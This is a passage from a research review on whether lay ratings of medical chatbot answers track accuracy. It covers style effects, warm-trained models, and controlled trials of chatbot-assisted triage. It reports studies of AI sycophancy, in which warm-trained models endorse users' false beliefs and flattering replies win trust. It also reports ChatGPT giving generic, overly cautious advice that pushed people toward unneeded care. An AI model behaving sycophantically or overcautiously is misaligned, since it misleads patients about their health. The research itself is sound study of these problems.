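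This study reports the clearest defeat for a chatbot in this literature, but it is not evidence about lay people, because all three raters were physicians who also co-wrote the paper. They were supposed to be blind to the source but correctly identified the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time. The questions were hard and in German, and the model was the free version of ChatGPT from 2023. A current model would very likely do better.

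The same raters also scored the language of each answer. They gave ChatGPT a median of 2 out of 5 for the quality of its information, but 4, 5 and 3 for the quality of its language. One of them saw no difference between ChatGPT's language and the physicians'. A lay reader can judge the language about as well as these doctors could, but has little way to discover that Actrapid is not a painkiller. Measuring how much fluency and length raise lay ratings requires different experiments.

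Lay people are not always more generous judges than experts. The patient panel that rated replies to messages from people with cancer was far less willing than the physicians to trust the chatbot on medical decisions. In the survey by Buhr and colleagues, patients who had used language models for their own illness gave the models a median of 5 out of 6 for being easy to understand and 4 for medical accuracy, so they did distinguish between clarity and accuracy. But this was a general doubt about chatbots, which would lower their trust in good and bad answers alike without helping them identify the bad ones.

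### Which rating questions are about accuracy

Much of the confusion in this research comes from treating "patients rated it highly" as one finding. Researchers ask lay users very different questions, and those users are well placed to answer only some of them.

| What the user rates | Example | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Armbruster and colleagues | Manner |
| Ease of understanding | Reis and colleagues | Manner |
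| Comfort with following the advice | TAIGHA scale | The user's feelings |
| Usefulness | Armbruster and colleagues | Manner and accuracy together |
| Reliability | Reis and colleagues | Accuracy, as the user guesses it |
| Whether the advice should improve health | TAIGHA scale | Accuracy, as the user guesses it |

Users' ratings of empathy are decisive, because an answer that felt cold to a patient was cold for that patient. Their ratings of how easy an answer is to understand are nearly as trustworthy, although people can think they have understood when they haven't. Researchers can check understanding with a quiz. In one study in the meta-analysis, GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language, and patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10. Users' ratings of reliability are less trustworthy, because judging reliability requires medical facts that users don't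 have.

The TAIGHA scale in the table is a questionnaire that measures trust in a particular piece of AI health advice. It comes from *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026). Users score ten statements from 1 to 5. Five measure trust and five measure distrust, and each set contains cognitive items, about what the advice will lead to, and affective items, about how the user feels.

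"The AI provides advice that should lead to better health" and "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks" are cognitive items, while "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" is an affective one. Going by the wording, three of the ten statements are about consequences and seven are about feelings, so a high total could come mostly from an answer that reassured the reader.

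Scoring the three cognitive items separately wouldn't solve this. Answers to the different trust items were strongly correlated (0.75 on average), so people who felt comfortable with the advice also tended to believe that it would work. They may have felt reassured because they had judged the content to be good, but they could equally have inferred that it was good because they felt reassured, and the scale can't be used to tell which.

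To validate the trust questionnaire, Kopka and colleagues gave each of 385 people in the UK one of 27 cases. Participants chose between emergency care, a non-emergency appointment and self-care, read advice from an OpenAI model, chose again and then filled in the questionnaire. For 146 of them, the advice differed from their first choice. Among these participants, scores on the questionnaire had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to the AI's recommendation. The correlation was 0.24 for a widely used questionnaire about trust in automated systems and 0.07 for a measure of people's general tendency to trust technology.

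A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in who switched, so even a carefully built trust scale only weakly predicts whether a given person will act on the advice. Its predictive power may be lower than the figure suggests, because participants reported their trust after making the second choice, and someone who has just changed their mind on a chatbot's advice has a reason to say they trust it.

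The validation compared trust scores with other questionnaires and with whether people followed the advice, but not with whether the advice was correct. That is reasonable for a scale meant to measure trust. Kopka and colleagues also suggest using the scale to find cases where people rely too much on poor advice. That would require giving some participants correct advice and others incorrect advice on the same case, then checking whether the second group trusted it less.

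## Length, fluency, confidence and warmth as causes of high ratings

Lay readers who can't tell whether a medical answer is correct can still notice its length, fluency, confidence and warmth. It is reasonable to judge a human adviser by these signs, because a person who knows little about a subject usually can't say much about it. But a language model's wrong answers can be as long and fluent as its right ones, so the same signs may be much less useful for judging a chatbot's advice.

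Showing that people reward a feature like length for its own sake requires an experiment. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers were four times as long as the physicians', but their content also differed, and either difference could explain the high ratings. Researchers can separate these explanations by writing versions of one answer that differ only in length, tone or stated certainty, and showing each version to a random group of readers. If one version then gets higher ratings, the difference can't be due to accuracy.

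### A formula for preferences

Researchers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, instead of asking for a rating. A common way to model the choice is to take the differences between answers A and B, multiply each by a weight for how much people care about it, and add them up. The logistic function then turns the total, z, into a probability:

z = a × (difference in accuracy) + b × (difference in length) + c × (difference in warmth)

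P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When z is 0, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. As z grows, A's chance approaches 100%.

In an invented example, being correct has a weight of 0.4 and every extra 100 words has a weight of 0.5. If a correct and a wrong answer are equally long and equally warm, people choose the correct one 60% of the time. If the wrong answer is 80 words longer, people choose each equally often. If it is 200 words longer, its net advantage is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, and people choose it 65% of the time. If it is also one point warmer on a scale where each point has a weight of 0.3, people choose it 71% of the time.

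The raters in this example care about accuracy, and this would show in a study that compared answers of equal length. But they would usually pick the wrong answer if it was much longer. The same people can therefore prefer accurate answers in one study and wrong ones in another, depending on which answers the researchers compare.

### What style control can and cannot remove

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, ranks models with a version of this formula. Each model has a single strength score, and z is the difference between the two models' scores. These scores don't measure accuracy. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists, a method they call style control. Because they estimate the strength scores and the style weights together, a model's adjusted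 score shows how well it would do against answers of the same length and formatting.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Adjusting for all four moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues have since added emojis and emotional tone to these features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes another leaderboard, also adjusts for loading time.

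LMSYS acknowledges that nobody assigned the lengths at random, and longer answers may also be better answers. If they are, the weight for length includes some of the effect of quality, and style control removes that effect from the model's score. The published weights show how leaving out one variable can inflate the weight of another. When the operators left length out of the formula, the weight for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included, probably because answers with lists also tend to be long. No version of the formula includes accuracy, so the weight for length could also be too high if accurate answers tend to be longer.

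Style control also doesn't adjust for any feature that nobody has listed. If a model wins votes by flattering people, the flattery still counts towards its adjusted score. If voters can't spot a factual error, adjusting for length won't make their votes reflect it. The adjusted ranking is useful for seeing what people prefer at equal length, but it still measures approval rather than accuracy.

### Longer explanations and cleaner prose

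Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of length directly. They took exam and trivia questions that three models had answered, and had the models present each answer with a long explanation, a short explanation or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The version without an explanation was a sentence of about nine words that gave the answer and said how sure the model was. The 179 participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

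Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained useful information about reliability that didn't reach the reader.

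The long versions gave reasons, so this is not quite a test of padding. A reader may sensibly trust an answer with reasons more than a bare assertion, but a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer too. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the researchers supplied sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

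Fluency may raise ratings in much the same way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then had each quality scored separately, so that good writing could not make up for factual errors. This improved the language models' judgements, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. Telling lay raters to concentrate on accuracy may not help much if they don't know which facts are wrong. Automated raters are not a simple replacement, since *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that they also put style above factuality and safety.

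### Saying "I'm not sure"

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how much confidence each answer expressed. Participants were most confident when the text included "I am sure", less so with "I am somewhat sure" and least with "I am not sure". This held for all three models.

Whether this helps people depends on whether the stated certainty matches the accuracy. To simulate a chatbot that reports its certainty accurately, the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability. In this subset, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little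 help to people who have no better source. A patient can usually ring a doctor, so an accurate warning that advice is uncertain may be more useful in medicine than in an exam.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI model. People who saw expressions of uncertainty in the model's answers were less likely to over-rely on it and answered more questions correctly. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" worked better than impersonal ones, although both give the reader the same information.

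Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had less success using numbers and colours to show uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups saw the same text with an uncertainty score for the whole reply, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading behind the less certain words.

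The shading made people agree with the chatbot more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also did fewer web searches and checked fewer links, perhaps because the scores made it look as if someone had already checked the answer. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The displays may have given readers little useful information, because the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Overconfidence also limits any plan to have chatbots state their confidence. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health was about as confident in its wrong triage decisions as in its right ones. Readers would learn almost nothing from confidence figures like these, and seeing them would probably make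 readers trust the advice more.

### Training a model to be warm

Warmth is harder to isolate than length, because training a model to sound warmer may also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured this side effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one more warmly without changing its meaning or facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each warm model with its original version on questions with known answers.

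The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on medical exam questions. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably reflects the worst-affected models and conditions. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, illustrates the problem with the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label this a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

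Several checks suggest that warmth was the cause. When the team trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The warm models' answers were shorter, and shorter answers had slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would see little sign of a problem.

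The five models date from 2024, and companies may use more advanced training that avoids some of the damage. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they don't know whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

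Their experiment doesn't show whether warmth raises ratings. People confirmed that the warm models sounded warmer, but the main results are about errors, not about which model people preferred. To test the effect on ratings, a researcher has to change the tone and keep the advice the same.

### Agreeing with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, they asked 804 Americans to imagine being a person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the person had done, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

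Endorsement raised the quality rating by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, while the warm style had no significant effect. The experiment could have missed a small effect of style, perhaps up to a third of a point. People who seem to like a chatbot's friendly manner may mostly like being agreed with, since agreement often comes in a friendly tone.

The second experiment varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

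| Experiment | Participants | Quality of reply | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style varied | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

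In the second experiment, participants rated the quality of the same reply 0.64 points higher when they thought a person, rather than an AI, had written it, but it did not influence them more. A rating can therefore reveal little about how much a reply influences people.

None of the medical rating studies provides evidence this strong that people give the worse option higher ratings. But in the first two experiments, Reddit users' verdicts determined which reply counted as worse, and in the live chat nobody knew who was in the right. In the 2025 preprint of the same work, Cheng and colleagues say they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The study also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. A dislike of criticism may therefore explain part of the difference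 in ratings.

In medicine, the equivalent would be a patient who writes that the chest pain is surely indigestion. Experts could decide the right answer in advance, so there would be no doubt about which reply was worse. Some evidence suggests that models go along with such messages. The warm models made more errors when users stated false beliefs, and in the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's triage recommendation shifted more often when someone had played down the symptoms. But neither team measured whether patients would have preferred the more agreeable reply.

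### Telling a useful cue from a misleading one

Some people think it is a mistake to treat style as a contaminant. A textbook chapter published by Manning argues that style is intertwined with information, and that a model that is more fun to use provides something of value. There is a good case for this view in medicine. A longer answer has room for the danger signs that mean someone should go to hospital, and in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, longer answers had slightly lower error rates (0.32 percentage points lower per 100 characters). A patient who is embarrassed about drinking may admit more to a kind listener, and a frightened patient may be more willing to follow good advice if it is given warmly.

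The claims about warmth are plausible, but the experiments on warm and sycophantic models didn't test them. Ibrahim and colleagues used prewritten questions, so their experiment had no users who could disclose anything, and Cheng and colleagues studied disputes, not symptoms. A direct test would give people the same case to act out, vary only the chatbot's tone, and count how many relevant symptoms they mentioned.

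A researcher can test whether a cue helps people use advice by preparing a right and a wrong answer to each question, showing each answer with and without the cue, and recording how often people follow the answer. In the invented results below, a decision is good if the person follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| Version | Follow right answers | Follow wrong answers | Good decisions if 50% of answers are right | Good decisions if 90% are right |
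|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| Longer | 75% | 65% | 55% | 71% |
| With sources | 62% | 35% | 64% | 62% |

Unlike the extra length, the sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet if the chatbot is right nine times in ten, the longer version leads to the most good decisions because people follow its advice more often. This is the strongest argument for making an accurate assistant warm and thorough, even if people can't tell from its manner when it is wrong.

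The longer version has no benefit when half the answers are wrong, and it does harm when more than half are. Without an added instruction, even the best model in CARE-BENCH was right only slightly more than half the time. All bad decisions also count equally in the table, but waiting at home with a dangerous asthma attack because a chatbot said to is far worse than ignoring its correct advice to rest a sprained ankle.

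## Whether people decide better with a medical chatbot: the controlled trials

The best-known randomised trial of whether people make better medical decisions with a chatbot is the Oxford trial that produced the two conversations about a severe headache. The researchers also asked participants what they thought of chatbots, so the trial recorded both the opinions and the decisions of the same people.

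### How the Oxford trial worked

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers). All three had the same interface, and participants didn't know which model they were using. The researchers told the fourth group, the control, to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often that of the NHS, Britain's public health service.

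Each participant worked through up to two of ten written cases, and the researchers stopped when every group had produced 600 responses. The cases included a common cold, hay fever, gallstones, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and a bleed around the brain. Each case addressed the participant as "you" and described their symptoms, daily life and medical history. In one, the participant was a 20-year-old engineering student who got a sudden, severe headache at the cinema with friends. The cases included unnecessary details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered, as a real patient would.

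People in the chatbot groups had to send at least one message per case and could send as many as they liked. Everyone then answered two questions.

The first was which healthcare service they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E (the hospital emergency department) or an ambulance. Three doctors had revised each case until they agreed on the best option, and a response counted as correct only if it matched their choice exactly. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

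For the second question, participants had to name every medical condition they considered relevant to their decision. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that could explain each case, and the researchers merged the four lists into a gold standard. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list, regardless of any wrong guesses, and the scoring software accepted misspellings.

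The team published its plan before collecting any data, which made it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards. The researchers replaced 98 participants because a model had failed to reply to them, and they changed their rule for when to stop, so the groups ranged from 301 to 343 people. Another 101 people dropped out partway through the cases, in similar numbers from each group. None of these problems looks serious enough to explain the results.

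### Chatbot users named fewer conditions and chose no better

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the cases and asked it the same two questions, with no lay user involved. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
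| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | about 46% (estimate) | about 43% (estimate) |

The 46% is an estimate because Bean and colleagues report the comparison as an odds ratio. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 33% of the chatbot users' responses named a relevant condition, their odds were 0.33 / 0.67, or 0.493. Multiplying by 1.76 gives odds of 0.867 for the control group, which convert to a percentage of 0.867 / 1.867, or 46%.

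The starting figure of 33% is an assumption, but any value from 30% to 34.5% puts the control group 13 or 14 percentage points ahead. Allowing for the confidence interval, the gap could be about 9 to 18 points. Going from 33% to 46% makes a person about 40% more likely to name a relevant condition, though the odds ratio of 1.76 is easy to misread as "76% more likely".

The control group was also 1.57 times as likely as the chatbot groups to name a condition that the doctors had marked as dangerous. Each of the three chatbot groups did significantly worse than the control group at naming conditions, so one bad model can't account for the result.

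None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group on the level of care. The published test statistics imply that each was within two percentage points of the control group. The margin of error on each comparison is nearly six points either way, and slightly more because most people answered twice. The trial therefore rules out a large improvement, but it could easily have missed a benefit to five people in every hundred.

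All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. People using GPT-4o tended to choose very slightly more urgent care than the control group. A randomly chosen response from a GPT-4o user would be more urgent than one from the control group 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. This difference was not statistically significant either, after correcting for the three comparisons.

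Choosing the right level of care matters more for a patient's safety than naming the condition. Someone who goes to A&E with a bleed around the brain has made the right decision even if they thought it was a migraine. So the finding that chatbots didn't measurably help people choose where to go is probably more important than the finding that they made people worse at naming conditions, although the second finding is statistically stronger.

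The results for identifying conditions and for choosing the level of care also have different causes. If every user had copied the model's answer to the full case, more than 90% would have named a relevant condition, so nearly all of the shortfall came from the interaction between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. On the level of care, copying Llama 3's answers would have made only 48.8% of users correct, about six points more than people managed with a search engine. The models' mistakes therefore explain much of the disappointing result on level of care, except with GPT-4o, where copying would have added more than 20 points.

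### People recommended GPT-4o's kind of help anyway

After finishing their cases, participants said how likely they would be to recommend chatbots to friends or family, for medical purposes and for general use. The GPT-4o group was more likely than the control group to recommend them for both (P < 0.0001), although it had been worse at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing a level of care.

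People who used Llama 3 or Command R+ also did worse than the control group at identifying conditions, but they were not significantly more likely to recommend chatbots. Because participants didn't know which model they had, ChatGPT's reputation can't explain why only GPT-4o raised approval. Something about its replies must have made the difference, but the trial wasn't designed to identify what.

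For GPT-4o, then, the trial supports the claim that using a chatbot can raise people's approval of chatbots without improving their decisions. It doesn't show that people rate the worse option higher, because the control group rated chatbots instead of the sources they had used. They might have rated the NHS website, for example, even higher.

Among the three chatbots, though, the one people liked best, GPT-4o, was also the one whose users did best, although its lead over Llama 3 could be chance. The confidence intervals for the average number of relevant conditions users named per case were 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o, 0.39 to 0.50 for Llama 3 and 0.34 to 0.43 for Command R+. Someone who used these recommendations to choose among the three would have chosen sensibly, but would still have been better at naming conditions with a search engine.

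Although participants liked GPT-4o more, those who used it were about as confident in their decisions as the control group. The Llama 3 group was also about as confident as the control group, and the Command R+ group was less confident. With all groups combined, people tended to be more confident when they were right, so they had at least some sense of when they might be wrong.

### A symptom checker helped where ChatGPT did not

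Researchers in Berlin ran a simpler trial in March 2024, in which people read advice rather than talking with a chatbot. The 600 participants lived in Germany and had no medical training. Each read one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Half then saw ChatGPT's answer, and the other half saw the result from Ada, a symptom checker, which is an app built to assess symptoms and suggest what to do about them. Everyone then chose again.

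| Share of correct decisions | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada's result improved people's decisions by 11 points, while ChatGPT's answer made no difference overall. The gap between the two was statistically significant.

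After reading ChatGPT's answer, people recognised more of the emergencies but fewer of the cases that needed no doctor, so their total stayed flat. The gain on emergencies could be chance, since the percentages are consistent with groups of only about 22 people. But both changes fit a general shift towards caution. Of those who saw ChatGPT's answer, 13% moved to a more urgent choice and 4% to a less urgent one. Whether that leaves people better or worse off depends on how many needless appointments one would accept for each emergency caught.

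In the Berlin trial, the researchers pasted the whole case into ChatGPT themselves, along with a standard question about urgency, so poor descriptions by participants can't explain the lack of improvement. Unwillingness to take advice from software can't explain it either, because participants improved after seeing Ada's advice. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT's advice was too cautious for people with minor problems. In an interview accompanying the trial, one participant complained that ChatGPT's answer was generic and told him to see a doctor soon if his symptoms were new or getting worse, even though he had already described them.

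The same design may also overstate how much Ada helps, because at home its users have to answer its questions themselves and could get them wrong. The researchers chose Ada because it had been among the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, so its success isn't evidence that symptom checkers in general help. Every group saw advice, so some of the change could come from people considering the case a second time, although this should have affected both groups equally.

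### Larger trials and newer models

A trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan is much bigger than either of these. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gives a sample of 6,360 adults in mainland China. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, or an ordinary search engine. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, named up to three possible causes and chose one of four levels of care. They then used their assigned tool and answered again.

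According to the registry entry for Syfrah (2025), data collection ran from April to July 2025, with 12 cases for each level of care. The November 2025 version of the entry contains no results, but they should be far more precise than the Oxford trial's. If the two groups are about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference in triage accuracy will be about 2.5 points, small enough to detect a modest benefit that the Oxford trial could have missed. Everyone also answers once without help, which separates what the tool added from what people already knew.

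However, one of its rules could bias the comparison. The researchers exclude anyone in the search group who finished in under three minutes and anyone in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. A careless participant who took four minutes would therefore be counted in the search group but excluded from the DeepSeek group. Six minutes may well be the minimum for a proper conversation with a chatbot, but removing more hasty participants from the DeepSeek group would make DeepSeek look better than it is. An analysis that included everyone would show how much this matters.

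*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google trial with people who were ill at the time. The researchers offered a chatbot to Fitbit app users from June 2025 to April 2026, and 13,917 people described their symptoms to it. The chatbot always ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the researchers randomly gave it one of five sets of instructions. One set only told it to stick to health topics, so the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four made it question the user before giving its final list of possible diagnoses.

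All four questioning versions were more accurate than the user-led one. A diagnosis counted as accurate if the chatbot's top five included the one participants later reported getting from their own doctor. The two versions that followed the standard questions taught to doctors reached 77.5%, and the two that made up their own reached 72.1%. Breda and colleagues report an average advantage of 27.6% but don't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, so the user-led version was right either about 47% or about 59% of the time.

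This is a real benefit, found in a randomised trial with real symptoms, but the trial measured the chatbot's answers rather than people's decisions. Everyone had an AI, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse with a search engine. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Most people whose symptoms cleared up by themselves, for whom staying at home was the right choice, wouldn't have one. The trial does show that a chatbot's accuracy with real patients depends a great deal on how it conducts the conversation, even with the same model.

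The clearest benefit to people's own answers comes from a trial of medical students rather than lay users. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students in a control group. Much of the advantage came from a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the blood vessels. 85.3% of the students with a model diagnosed it correctly, while nobody in the control group did.

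Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, which probably helped. But training can't be the whole explanation, since Bean and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one. The rarity of the diseases may matter as much. The Oxford cases were common conditions that many people would recognise or could find on a health website, and the Oxford researchers acknowledge that results might differ for rare ones. A search engine is little help to someone with an unusual disease unless they already know roughly what to look for, so a chatbot has more to add.

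### Would a newer model change the result?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were all old by the time the Oxford results came out in February 2026. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that OpenAI, citing internal data, said ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at answering health questions than the one in the trial, which it has retired. Outside tests give this claim some support. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added GPT-5.3 Instant to their comparison of triage formats, it was right 81.5% of the time with patient-style messages, against 70.1% for the five original models.

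One of the trial's co-authors, a GP, anticipates this objection in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* and replies that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. This only partly answers the objection, because although the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health and the test of 15 chatbots on psychiatric emergencies found serious errors in 2026, neither involved lay users.

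Judging by the Oxford figures, a better model would probably help more with triage than with naming conditions. The old models already named conditions correctly about 95% of the time when they had the whole case, so a model that knows more medicine but talks to people in the same way would probably not close most of the gap between the models' accuracy and their users'. On triage the old models were right only 56% of the time, so a more accurate one would have better advice to pass on, and it would be surprising if none of the improvement reached users.

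Newer models may also be better at conversation, but the evidence is mixed. The Google trial shows that the right instructions can make even a fairly old model ask people useful questions. But in CARE-BENCH, models from 2026 asked for more information in only about a fifth of the replies where they should have. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit or whether the gap between the model's knowledge and the user's decision would just widen.

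So the Oxford percentages shouldn't be read as an estimate of how people do with ChatGPT today. OpenAI's figures don't provide that estimate either, because they measure the model's mistakes, not its users' decisions. Settling the question requires repeating the trial. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (*Study*, 2026).

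### Invented cases, low stakes and a good control source

The other objections would apply whichever model the researchers had used. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, told CNA that people asking about made-up scenarios may behave differently from people asking about their own health. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result. A real patient can answer a question that the case description doesn't cover, such as whether it hurts to press on the stomach. But the participants had a written summary of everything relevant, while real patients have to notice their symptoms and find words for them.

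Bean and colleagues argue that using written cases limits the risk to participants, and they suggest moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in this one. They accept that written cases leave out the urgency and stress of a real illness.

The stakes were also low. Participants received £2.25 whatever they answered, and some of them surely didn't try very hard. If carelessness affected all the groups equally, it would shrink any difference between them, which could help explain why the triage scores were so close. It would explain why chatbot users did worse at naming conditions only if it hurt them more than the other groups. This is possible, because a three-word search may still lead to a page that lists the danger signs, while a three-word message to a chatbot may get an answer to the wrong question. But plenty of people also put little effort into asking a chatbot about a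 real sore throat, so this may be less of a flaw in the trial than it seems.

Participants needed to name only one condition from a list that four doctors had contributed to, which may have been too lenient. Leniency raises everyone's score, so it could have helped put the control group ahead only if people with a search engine listed more conditions and so had more chances of a match. Chatbot users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, which left them little room to score by guessing. The main triage score was too strict to show whether a chatbot turned dangerous mistakes into small ones, because choosing A&E when the doctors had chosen an ambulance counted as just as wrong as choosing to stay at home. The researchers also compared how urgent the groups' choices were, and found no significant difference there either.

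The control group most limits how far the result generalizes. Many of its members used the NHS website, which is free, written for the public, and designed around the same health service that the answer options described. Matching it is a respectable result for a general-purpose chatbot. In a country with no equivalent, or for someone who can't read the local language well, the alternative to a chatbot may be much worse, so the same chatbot could improve decisions. The Huazhong trial will give some indication of this, because its control group used Chinese and international search engines.

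When the researchers made the comparison, it was fair for people in Britain, who would really have used the NHS website. AI summaries in search results were still in limited use in the autumn of 2024. A new control group that used search engines normally would read a good deal of AI-written advice before reaching the NHS website, so the comparison would be harder to repeat now.

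## Where consultations between lay users and chatbots break down

In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o could name a relevant condition for nearly every case, but only about a third of the people who used it named one. Bean and colleagues checked the transcripts to see whether a relevant condition had come up in each conversation. This distinguishes information lost before the chatbot replied from information lost afterwards.

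### Counting the losses

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Given the full text of the cases, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. In conversations with users, it mentioned one 65.7% of the time, and at most 34.5% of users put one in their final answer. The rate fell by 29 percentage points between the full-text test and the chatbot's mention in conversation, and by at least 31 points between that mention and the user's final answer.

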